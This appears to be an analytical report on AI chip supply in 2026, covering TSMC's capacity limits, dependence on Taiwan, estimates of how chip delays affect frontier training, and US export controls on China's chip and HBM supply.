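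A factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Wei said in January that the money TSMC was about to spend would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with the main increase coming in 2028 and 2029. The 2026 shortage therefore results from decisions TSMC made in about 2023 and 2024, when packaging was Nvidia's bottleneck and TSMC had spare N5 capacity.

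The immediate limit is space for new machines in cleanrooms, the filtered halls where chips are made. Chiam and colleagues expected this to keep TSMC's capacity below demand for two years. TSMC's past practice made the shortage worse, because it did not normally add capacity to a node that had reached its planned size. It made an exception for N3 in April 2026, when it announced three new fabs, and added a fourth in October. The dates below come from NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026).

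| New N3 fab | Planned volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

Until more N3 capacity opens, TSMC is converting N5 equipment to N3, moving some production steps to other fabs and running its lines harder. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 lines to run above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. Conversion also removes N5 capacity that AI chips need, since Blackwell uses an N5 variant and they expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin that year.

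The supply of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines could be the next limit, since TSMC, its rivals and the memory makers all depend on it. An analyst on the July call said that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. TSMC said it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans, because it arranges equipment with suppliers well in advance. The same analyst had asked directly in April whether EUV supply was a problem, and Wei replied only that he was very happy with TSMC's suppliers.

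That assurance may get harder to keep. TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once, compared with the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Goldman Sachs expects it to spend $85 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion. For now, cleanrooms look like a tighter limit than machines, because TSMC has described how long cleanrooms take to build but has reported no delay in getting machines.

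### Who gets the wafers, and at what price

TSMC could charge much more than it does. Wei said in July that it would not suddenly raise prices four or five times over, because customers could not survive that. Still, one analyst estimated in January that TSMC's average wafer price had risen about 20% a year for two years, though this includes the effect of customers moving to more expensive nodes. Huang answered that higher prices had only covered rising costs, and that TSMC's profits had grown because its fabs were fuller and more productive. Its gross margin rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Some memory makers earn considerably more, and Wei said he was jealous of them.

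A seller that charges less than buyers would pay has to allocate its goods by something other than price. TSMC said in April that it does not "play favorites" among customers. But in July Wei described working with customers to allocate wafers and balance the supply of CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators, which involves choosing. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a kingmaker. They think it gives AI clear priority over consumer electronics, because large, complex AI chips sell for more and account for most of the company's growth.

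Apple's position shows that the priority is not absolute. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that Nvidia is TSMC's biggest customer, with Apple close behind. Chen's supply-chain sources said in September that these two still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Annapurna, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, had recently obtained more N3 capacity as it expanded its range of AI chips.

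Most AI developers never deal with TSMC. Their growth depends on which companies' chips they can rent or buy, and on how many wafers those chip designers have. Anthropic, for example, is one of the outside customers behind the large increase in Google's TPU orders. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $6 billion in February 2026, and Chiam and colleagues believe it would have risen further with more computing power. A developer whose software runs on both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs can draw on two designers' wafers.

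Small developers had a harder time getting compute. When Chiam and colleagues asked the specialised cloud companies they knew for small clusters in early 2026, everything was already booked. Rental prices were rising even for Hopper GPUs, which were almost two generations old.

Companies cannot quickly get around the capacity shortage by designing their own chips. TSMC said in January that customers now have to start working with it at least two to three years ahead. The largest cloud companies have begun asking TSMC for capacity directly, even though they often buy their chips from other companies. The long lead time favours companies that can commit money years in advance, as do the long memory contracts.

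TSMC already holds much of the information a regulator would want. It knows its customers' product plans for several years ahead and roughly how far along their data centres are. But it collects this information to protect its own investments, and customers might share less if they expected a government to see it.

### Dependence on Taiwan

Mint reports that TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and that it makes nearly all of its 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. TSMC starts each new node there because the first fabs need to work closely with its research teams. Taiwan has to import fuel for its power stations. During the conflict in the Middle East in April 2026, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas to last until at least May and was looking for more. TSMC expected no disruption in the near term.

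Arizona is the main alternative site. The first fab there has been making chips on N4, a variant of N5, since late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Wei said in January that its defect rate was almost as low as in Taiwan. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the site in 2026, and AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors made there. But the fab cannot make N3 wafers for Rubin or the newest TPUs. The second fab will start making N3 wafers in the third quarter of 2027, and its output will take another year or two to build up.

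Even chips made in Arizona have depended on Taiwan for packaging. TSMC had no advanced packaging plant in the United States in 2026, so it flew the wafers back to Taiwan, according to TecnoAndroid. It plans two such plants in Arizona, and in January it was applying for permits for the first. Until they open, an AI chip made in Arizona can avoid Taiwan only if another company packages it.

Under a much larger long-term plan, TSMC has pledged $265 billion for ten fabs, the two packaging plants and a research centre. President Donald Trump gave the total as $365 billion at the December ceremony for the fifth fab, and the company corrected the figure, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026). Wei has said there is no firm schedule and that the pace will depend on the market.

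TSMC expects about 30% of its capacity at N2 and beyond to be in Arizona once the site is complete. By 周's count, it is now building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad, a similar split. Even if TSMC carries out the whole plan, an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could stop most of the world's advanced chip production.

Moving production to Arizona spreads the geographical risk but leaves TSMC in charge. TSMC is also considering a fab in Texas and has discussed leasing part of Terafab, the chip complex Elon Musk is planning there. Wei's condition is that TSMC run any such fab itself.

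### Samsung and Intel

Besides TSMC, only Samsung and Intel make leading-edge chips. The shortage has given them a chance to win orders, and in July 2026 Chen reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that unmet orders were spilling over to other foundries. Samsung has won work on Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, though Tesla is also developing both with TSMC. Samsung has also entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, according to Chiam and colleagues, but TSMC still makes Nvidia's main GPUs.

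Intel has strong backing from the US government, and its customers can expect some goodwill in Washington. So far its clearest progress in AI is in packaging, where Google and Amazon are adopting its technology to different degrees. This does little to reduce their need for TSMC, since Intel can package dies that TSMC has made. Wei said in July that he welcomed the competition because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

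Changing foundries is slow because a chip designed for one company's process must be largely redone for another's. In January Wei estimated that preparation would take two to three years and increasing production another one to two. In July he said the whole process would take about five years. He has an interest in making it sound difficult, and Tesla's approach suggests that a customer can shorten the wait by designing for two foundries from the start. Even on his lower estimate, a designer that decided in 2026 to leave TSMC would not get large volumes elsewhere until about 2029.

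## How far chip supply sets the pace of frontier training

The world's supply of AI computing power kept growing fast despite these defects and shortages. Epoch AI measures this supply in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, when buyers rushed for the H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

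Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant. The data end in July 2026, before Nvidia had recorded any Rubin sales, so a lull between chip generations could explain it. Epoch AI's older fit, from January, gives growth of 3.3-fold a year, but it starts in 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023.

These rates describe new chips. The total stock can grow quickly even when sales are flat, because old chips keep working. By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total of a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 13 million of those were sold in 2025. If 2026 sales had only matched those of 2025, the stock would still have grown by two thirds. It grew much faster, by 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

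### Looking for the Blackwell delay

If the packaging defect of 2024 had slowed the whole industry, chip sales should show a dip in the second half of that year. Adding up the January estimates for every type of chip gives these totals, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Quarter | New computing power sold | Growth on previous quarter | Blackwell's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 0.92 | – | 0 |
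| April–June 2024 | 1.12 | 21% | 0 |
| July–September 2024 | 1.36 | 22% | 0 |
| October–December 2024 | 1.90 | 40% | 0.51 |
| January–March 2025 | 2.72 | 43% | 1.32 |
| April–June 2025 | 3.05 | 12% | 1.65 |
| July–September 2025 | 3.89 | 28% | 2.24 |

Sales did not dip in 2024, but growth in the two middle quarters was slightly below 26%, the quarterly equivalent of growing 2.5-fold a year. By the third quarter, sales were about 7% below where steady growth at that rate from the start of the year would have put them, and by the fourth they were above that trend.

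The loss was small mainly because Nvidia kept making Hopper GPUs. A B200 needs two large dies and an H100 needs one, so each Blackwell die adds only about a quarter more computing power than a Hopper die. If Nvidia had sold its first 200,000 Blackwell GPUs three months earlier, in place of the 400,000 Hopper GPUs that need the same number of dies, world sales of computing power in the third quarter of 2024 would have been about 8% higher, close to the shortfall in the table.

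The estimates are too coarse to rule out a brief interruption. Epoch AI infers most of them from companies' revenue, and some entries are clearly averages. For example, Amazon's Trainium2 chip is listed at exactly 125,000 units in every quarter of 2024.

Sales figures also don't show how many chips buyers have but can't yet use. From October 2024 to June 2025, Nvidia sold about 1.4 million Blackwell GPUs, which made up 45% of all new computing power. Some of them went into the GB200 racks whose backplane faults were still keeping laboratories from their largest training runs in August 2025. The share is unknown, but it may well have been large enough that the rack faults set back frontier training more than the packaging defect did.

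### From world supply to a single run

No developer has more than a modest share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading laboratories were using at the end of 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
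| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five laboratories together had 6.1 million chips. Newly sold chips take time to install, so probably only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million sold were running by then, and the laboratories had between 38% and 51% of those. Smaller developers used some of the rest, and others ran systems that have little to do with chatbots, such as the software that picks advertisements and posts on social networks.

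A laboratory can therefore grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, rising from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of a 30% rise in the hourly price of GPUs that year. By November, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

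The two companies' computing power can't grow faster than the world's total for long. If they started with 20% of the total and their share rose by a third each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, their growth would depend almost entirely on how many chips the industry could make.

A single training run uses only part of a developer's chips. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. At the speed and utilisation of an H100 cluster using 16-bit numbers, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 29,000 H100s, or 2.5% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Over 100 days it would occupy 146,000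 H100s, or 8% of OpenAI's total.

The largest runs had room to grow about fivefold a year from 2020, faster than either the world's chip sales or OpenAI's stock of chips. But taking chips from other work to enlarge a run can mean turning away customers, and the cost of that was rising in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the world's capacity to generate text for users was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for it was growing about tenfold.

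Data center size also limits developers that want all their chips in one place. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Cottier (2026) expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Developers can spread a run over several sites, so this limit makes large runs harder but doesn't prevent them.

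### Why larger build-outs take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the growth of computing power would slow because each larger step takes longer to prepare. A company can rent a few hundred GPUs within days, but beyond a certain size it has to wait for someone to put up a building, and eventually for someone to build a chip factory:

| What the developer has to wait for | Investment in compute | Lead time |
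|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million–$1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a fab | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the top of the table to the bottom, investment increases tenfold four times and the wait grows by four to five years, so each tenfold increase adds about a year. If past trends continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030. The longer waits push that projection back to about 2035.

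An extra year for each tenfold expansion would not by itself cause a five-year delay, because OpenAI was already within a factor of 100 of a trillion dollars. The rest of the delay comes from assuming that investors would fund one step at a time, waiting to see whether each earned money before funding the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. The delays would therefore add up. The essay allows that the effect per tenfold expansion might be as little as four months, and notes that xAI built Colossus in 122 days.

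The largest laboratories have not slowed down since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and lenders have been less willing to wait for revenue than the argument assumes. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt supporting Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply.

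The argument fits TSMC much better, because TSMC is cautious about its customers' returns and needs years to build new fabs. So far, these long lead times have limited the supply of chips more than the laboratories' willingness to order them has.

### Anthropic's figures on training compute

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data that bear directly on how much chips matter. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to similar figures from OpenAI, gives the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since 2023. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts.

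According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the loss was 0.279 for three successive models from June 2024 to February 2025. It fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225. The improvement therefore sped up in 2026, while global chip sales grew no faster than before.

Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he says account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. That fits Sam McCandlish's figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most Claude models of 2026. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even without limiting its own pace.

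The 10^26 figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). It covers most of the models, but Vladimir Nesov, who forecasts AI scaling, replied that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Other developers may also need more compute for the same result, since McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家.

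Loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful. The three Claude models with the same loss scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The gap comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards good answers. The research group METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but that their capability scores had not started rising comparably faster.

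Chips are still important, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Reinforcement learning needs chips to generate the answers, and Epoch AI recounts that early in 2025 laboratories were already warning that they could keep scaling it up at that speed for only one or two more years before they ran out of computing power. Running experiments and generating artificial training data also require chips. The total FLOP of a final run has therefore become a poor measure of how much a developer depends on its chip supply.

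### What a three-month delay costs

With these growth rates it is possible to estimate how much a supply failure sets back the frontier. Suppose every new chip in the world arrives three months late. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the computing power on sale at any given date is then lower by

1 − 2.5^(−3/12) = 1 − 0.795 ≈ 20%

Algorithms improve in the meantime. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Researchers often multiply the two to get effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed with the older methods. If chips grow 2.5-fold and algorithms sixfold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and algorithms account for about two thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale. It makes up a 20% shortfall quickly:

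delay = 3 months × ln 2.5 ÷ ln 15 = 3 × 0.92 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 1 month

A three-month slip in the world's entire supply of new chips would therefore set effective compute back by about one month.

Even that is too pessimistic at first, because developers also train on the chips they already have. If sales stay flat for three months and then resume their usual growth, the world's total stock of chips is only about 2% below trend at the end of the three months, a gap the combined growth makes up in three days. A year later the gap is 13%, or about 19 days of that growth. It approaches 20%, and the full month, only after several years.

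A worldwide average also hides differences between developers. Nvidia's delay in 2024 did not affect Google's TPUs, so a laboratory that trained on TPUs was not set back and may have gained on its competitors.

### Whether better algorithms also need chips

The one-month figure depends on the questionable assumption that algorithms keep improving at the same pace when chips are late. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Epoch AI warned in its essay on lead times that a laboratory with less compute runs fewer or smaller experiments and so finds fewer improvements.

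The calculation can allow for this. Suppose some share of algorithmic progress depends on new chips and arrives three months late when they do, and call this share s:

delay = 3 months × (ln 2.5 + s × ln 6) ÷ ln 15

If s is 0, the delay is one month, as before. If s is 1, everything arrives late and the delay is the full three months. The table also tries the two ends of the range that Barnett cites for algorithmic progress, threefold and 60-fold a year:

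| Yearly gain from algorithms | No progress depends on new chips | Half depends on them | All depends on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.4 months | 2.2 months | 3 months |
| 6-fold | 1.0 month | 2.0 months | 3 months |
| 60-fold | 0.5 months | 1.8 months | 3 months |

The delay depends less on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is very uncertain, than on whether that progress requires chips. If half of the progress requires them, the delay is about two months at every rate in the table.

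Nobody has measured s, but it is surely below 1, because a laboratory whose new chips are late still has its old ones and would presumably drop its least promising experiments first. Losing a fifth of the compute should then reduce discoveries by less than a fifth. Researchers can also test many ideas on small models, although they have to confirm that a method still works at a larger scale before using it in an expensive run.

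On the other hand, s is probably rising, because AI agents now do part of the research and run on the same chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. In that case a chip shortage would slow research long before it stopped a final training run.

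A three-month slip in chip supply seems likely to delay frontier training by one to two months. A single company can choose to delay its own training by about as long. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Unlike a chip shortage, this decision doesn't slow Anthropic's competitors.

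The delay grows in proportion to the length of the interruption. If chip deliveries slipped by two years, the same formula gives a delay of 8 months with s at 0 and 16 months with s at one half. The assumption of steady algorithmic progress would be much harder to defend over a slip that long, because researchers would have far fewer chips than they had planned for throughout those two years.

### Money and power as rival limits

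Chips would matter less if developers ran out of money or electricity first. Money was not the main obstacle in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, which still did not buy enough computing power to meet demand.

Anthropic is a fairly young company, but it can pay for so much hardware through borrowing that its suppliers largely back. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and most of that debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5% because it has no such backing and its lenders are repaid after the others if things go wrong. A further $15.2 billion is funding five data centres, with similar support from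 Google. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but this depends on two suppliers with strong finances and their own reasons to want more TPUs in use.

Funding is also showing signs of strain. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding at this rate.

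Electricity is harder to judge as a constraint. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if growth continued. By comparison, OpenAI's whole fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Sites with a large grid connection are scarce, and Anthropic had to go to several developers in different regions to get enough of them. It could do so because many companies have land and power to offer, but no buyer can assemble a supply of leading-edge dies in the same way.

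CoreWeave reported that its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning money in May 2025, but only a few weeks by the end of the year. If power had been the tighter limit, finished chips would have piled up waiting for somewhere to run. One company's experience isn't conclusive, but it agrees with what cloud companies told TSMC in January 2026, that chip supply was limiting them more than electricity.

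Chip output could also still rise sharply. Broadcom's TPU deliveries doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to about 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than worldwide sales in the last quarter of 2024. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a newer, more powerful model. A better design can therefore partly make up for scarce wafers and packaging.

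### The 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that by 2030 the industry could supply one training run with about 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million). It named packaging and HBM as the main obstacles to chip production, but expected power to limit the largest run before chip supply did.

It was right about packaging and memory, at least through 2025. The estimate of 100 million also looks less extreme than it once did. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from their 2025 level, the world will have about 870 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, and the run would need 12% of them. That is still a far larger share than any developer has devoted to one run so far. A run the size of Grok 4 took under 1% of the chips operating at the end of 2025.

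The harder part of increasing computing power 2.5-fold each year is paying for it. AI chips give about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so spending would have to nearly double annually. The industry was heading for spending of about $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1% of the world's economic output. On this path it would spend around $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

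The forecast about power could still come true as well. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. If compute per watt improves by a third each year, as it did on average over the previous two years, 100 million H100-equivalents would draw about 35 gigawatts at the end of 2029, about 18 times the power OpenAI had for all its work in 2025.

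## US export controls on China's chip supply

The export controls that the United States has placed on China since October 2022 are the largest attempt to govern AI through the chip supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants or refuses licences. The controls have a narrower aim than most proposals for compute governance, because they are meant to keep one country short of computing power while leaving most others free to build as much as they like. But they work through the same few suppliers as those proposals would, and there are now four years of results.

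Over that time the controls have spread from finished chips to most of what goes into them:

| Layer | What needs a US licence | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | AI accelerators above a performance limit | October 2022, October 2023, January 2026 |
| Equipment | Tools, parts and software for making advanced logic and memory | October 2022, December 2024, January 2025 |
| Memory | HBM | December 2024 |
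| Foundry services | Advanced dies that the rules presume to be AI chips | January 2025, November 2026 |
| Remote access | Chips for data centres abroad that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | November 2026 |

The rules also apply to foreign companies. A product made abroad can fall under American law if its maker used American technology, software or tools, and advanced chip factories can't operate without them. The United States can therefore bar TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea from supplying a Chinese customer.

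The 2022 rule required a licence for any chip above certain performance limits. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but kept most of the originals' arithmetic speed. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the limits after learning that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the official text of the foundry rule. BIS then added controls on HBM in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

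The equipment controls keep the most advanced lithography machines away from SMIC, China's leading foundry. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own versions until after 2030. SMIC can still print fine patterns by exposing a layer several times with older deep-ultraviolet machines, but this is slow and expensive. In January 2025 the bureau also restricted parts and software that make those older machines more precise, and it widened its definition of advanced memory. It did the latter because the earlier definition followed a theoretical industry roadmap and missed some factories whose chips were just as advanced.

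### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 under earlier US restrictions. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a logic die that TSMC had made. TSMC told the Commerce Department and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

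Citing government officials, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. TSMC has not confirmed this. A later teardown, cited by Epoch AI, found TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C too, along with HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Each 910C joins two dies, so two million dies would be enough for a million accelerators, minus any that failed in packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025. One foundry may therefore have supplied enough logic dies for a year of Huawei's production because it failed to find out who its customer was buying for.

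The US Bureau of Industry and Security responded on 15 January 2025 by announcing the foundry rule and a second rule expanding the Entity List, which names firms that need a licence to receive American technology (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025)). The second rule added 14 companies in China, including Sophgo, and two in Singapore. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

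### How a foundry decides what it may ship

A foundry can't easily tell how powerful a customer's product will be. Its contract may forbid it to study the design files, and performance is hard to judge from them anyway. A customer can also take dies of modest performance to another company, which joins several of them into one fast accelerator. In earlier guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the legal performance limit.

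The 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. It presumes that a logic die made on a 16/14-nanometre node or anything newer is an AI chip for a data centre, which needs a licence. The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. The designer has official approval or counts as "authorised". The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, has no Chinese parent, and gives the foundry information that the foundry passes to the bureau every quarter.
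2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and attests that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies, such as Amkor or ASE, makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Nobody has to count real transistors, because the rule uses an approximation:

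transistors in a package = sum over its dies of (node's transistors per mm² × die area in mm²)

TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. A 100-square-millimetre die therefore counts as 22.4 billion transistors, which is under the 30 billion limit, but a package containing two of them counts as 44.8 billion and exceeds it. A single N3P die reaches the limit at about 134 square millimetres, less than a sixth of the largest size a lithography machine can print.

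The method relies on what manufacturers know firsthand. The foundry knows the process node and die area, and the packager knows how many dies went into the chip. Packaging matters to the rule because it is the last stage at which anyone can see how much silicon the product will contain. The approximation is crude, since it treats a video-game chip and an AI chip of the same size alike, but a customer can't change the result by misdescribing the chip.

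Authorised status was meant to be temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline from April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer remains authorised only if it has applied for approval, and then for only 180 days.

In November 2026 the bureau narrowed the two packaging routes for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is located (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the purpose was to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in third countries, and that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers could lose business. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers in Israel, a US ally, can't qualify as authorised and face immediate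 disruption unless they already have approval.

Together, these lists and quarterly reports amount to a working permit system for large advanced dies. The bureau published the rules for it about three months after the discovery of the Huawei die. It could act that quickly because so few foundries can make such dies.

### What China can make

SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's N3P. SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central. SMIC doesn't publish the output or yields of its advanced processes. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had reached nearly 40%, about double the yield a year earlier.

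Huawei has since moved from dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to dies of about 400 in the new Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. If flaws fall on the wafer at random, the gain is easy to estimate:

new yield = old yield^(new area ÷ old area) = 0.40^(400 ÷ 665) ≈ 58%

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Its breakdown shows how memory now determines what Huawei builds:

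| Model | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, ordinary memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese firm XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the chips have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei sells the 950PR for reading a user's prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer.

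Logic dies seem to limit Huawei's output less than memory does. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s need 2.14 million dies, and a wafer has room for about 140 of them. That requires about 26,000 wafers for the whole year at a 58% yield, or 51,000 at 30%. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines have reached 175,000 wafers in a month. SMIC also has to make phone chips and supply other customers, but Huawei would be unlikely to put slow memory on half its accelerators if it lacked good dies.

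The HBM ban took a long time to have an effect because Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before it began, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on CXMT. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. Other Chinese chip designers will compete with Huawei for that memory.

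In computing power, Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is just under 4%, and at most 6% if the errors all run in Huawei's favour. With Chinese HBM alone the share would be nearer 1% in 2028, but for a different reason than today:

| Nvidia's advantage over a Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
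| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power (the product) | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Memory is now the main obstacle to China's AI chip production, and US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and memory-making equipment keep it scarce. By 2028, China's weaker processors will matter almost as much, which makes the older controls on lithography important again. Smuggling could help but wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

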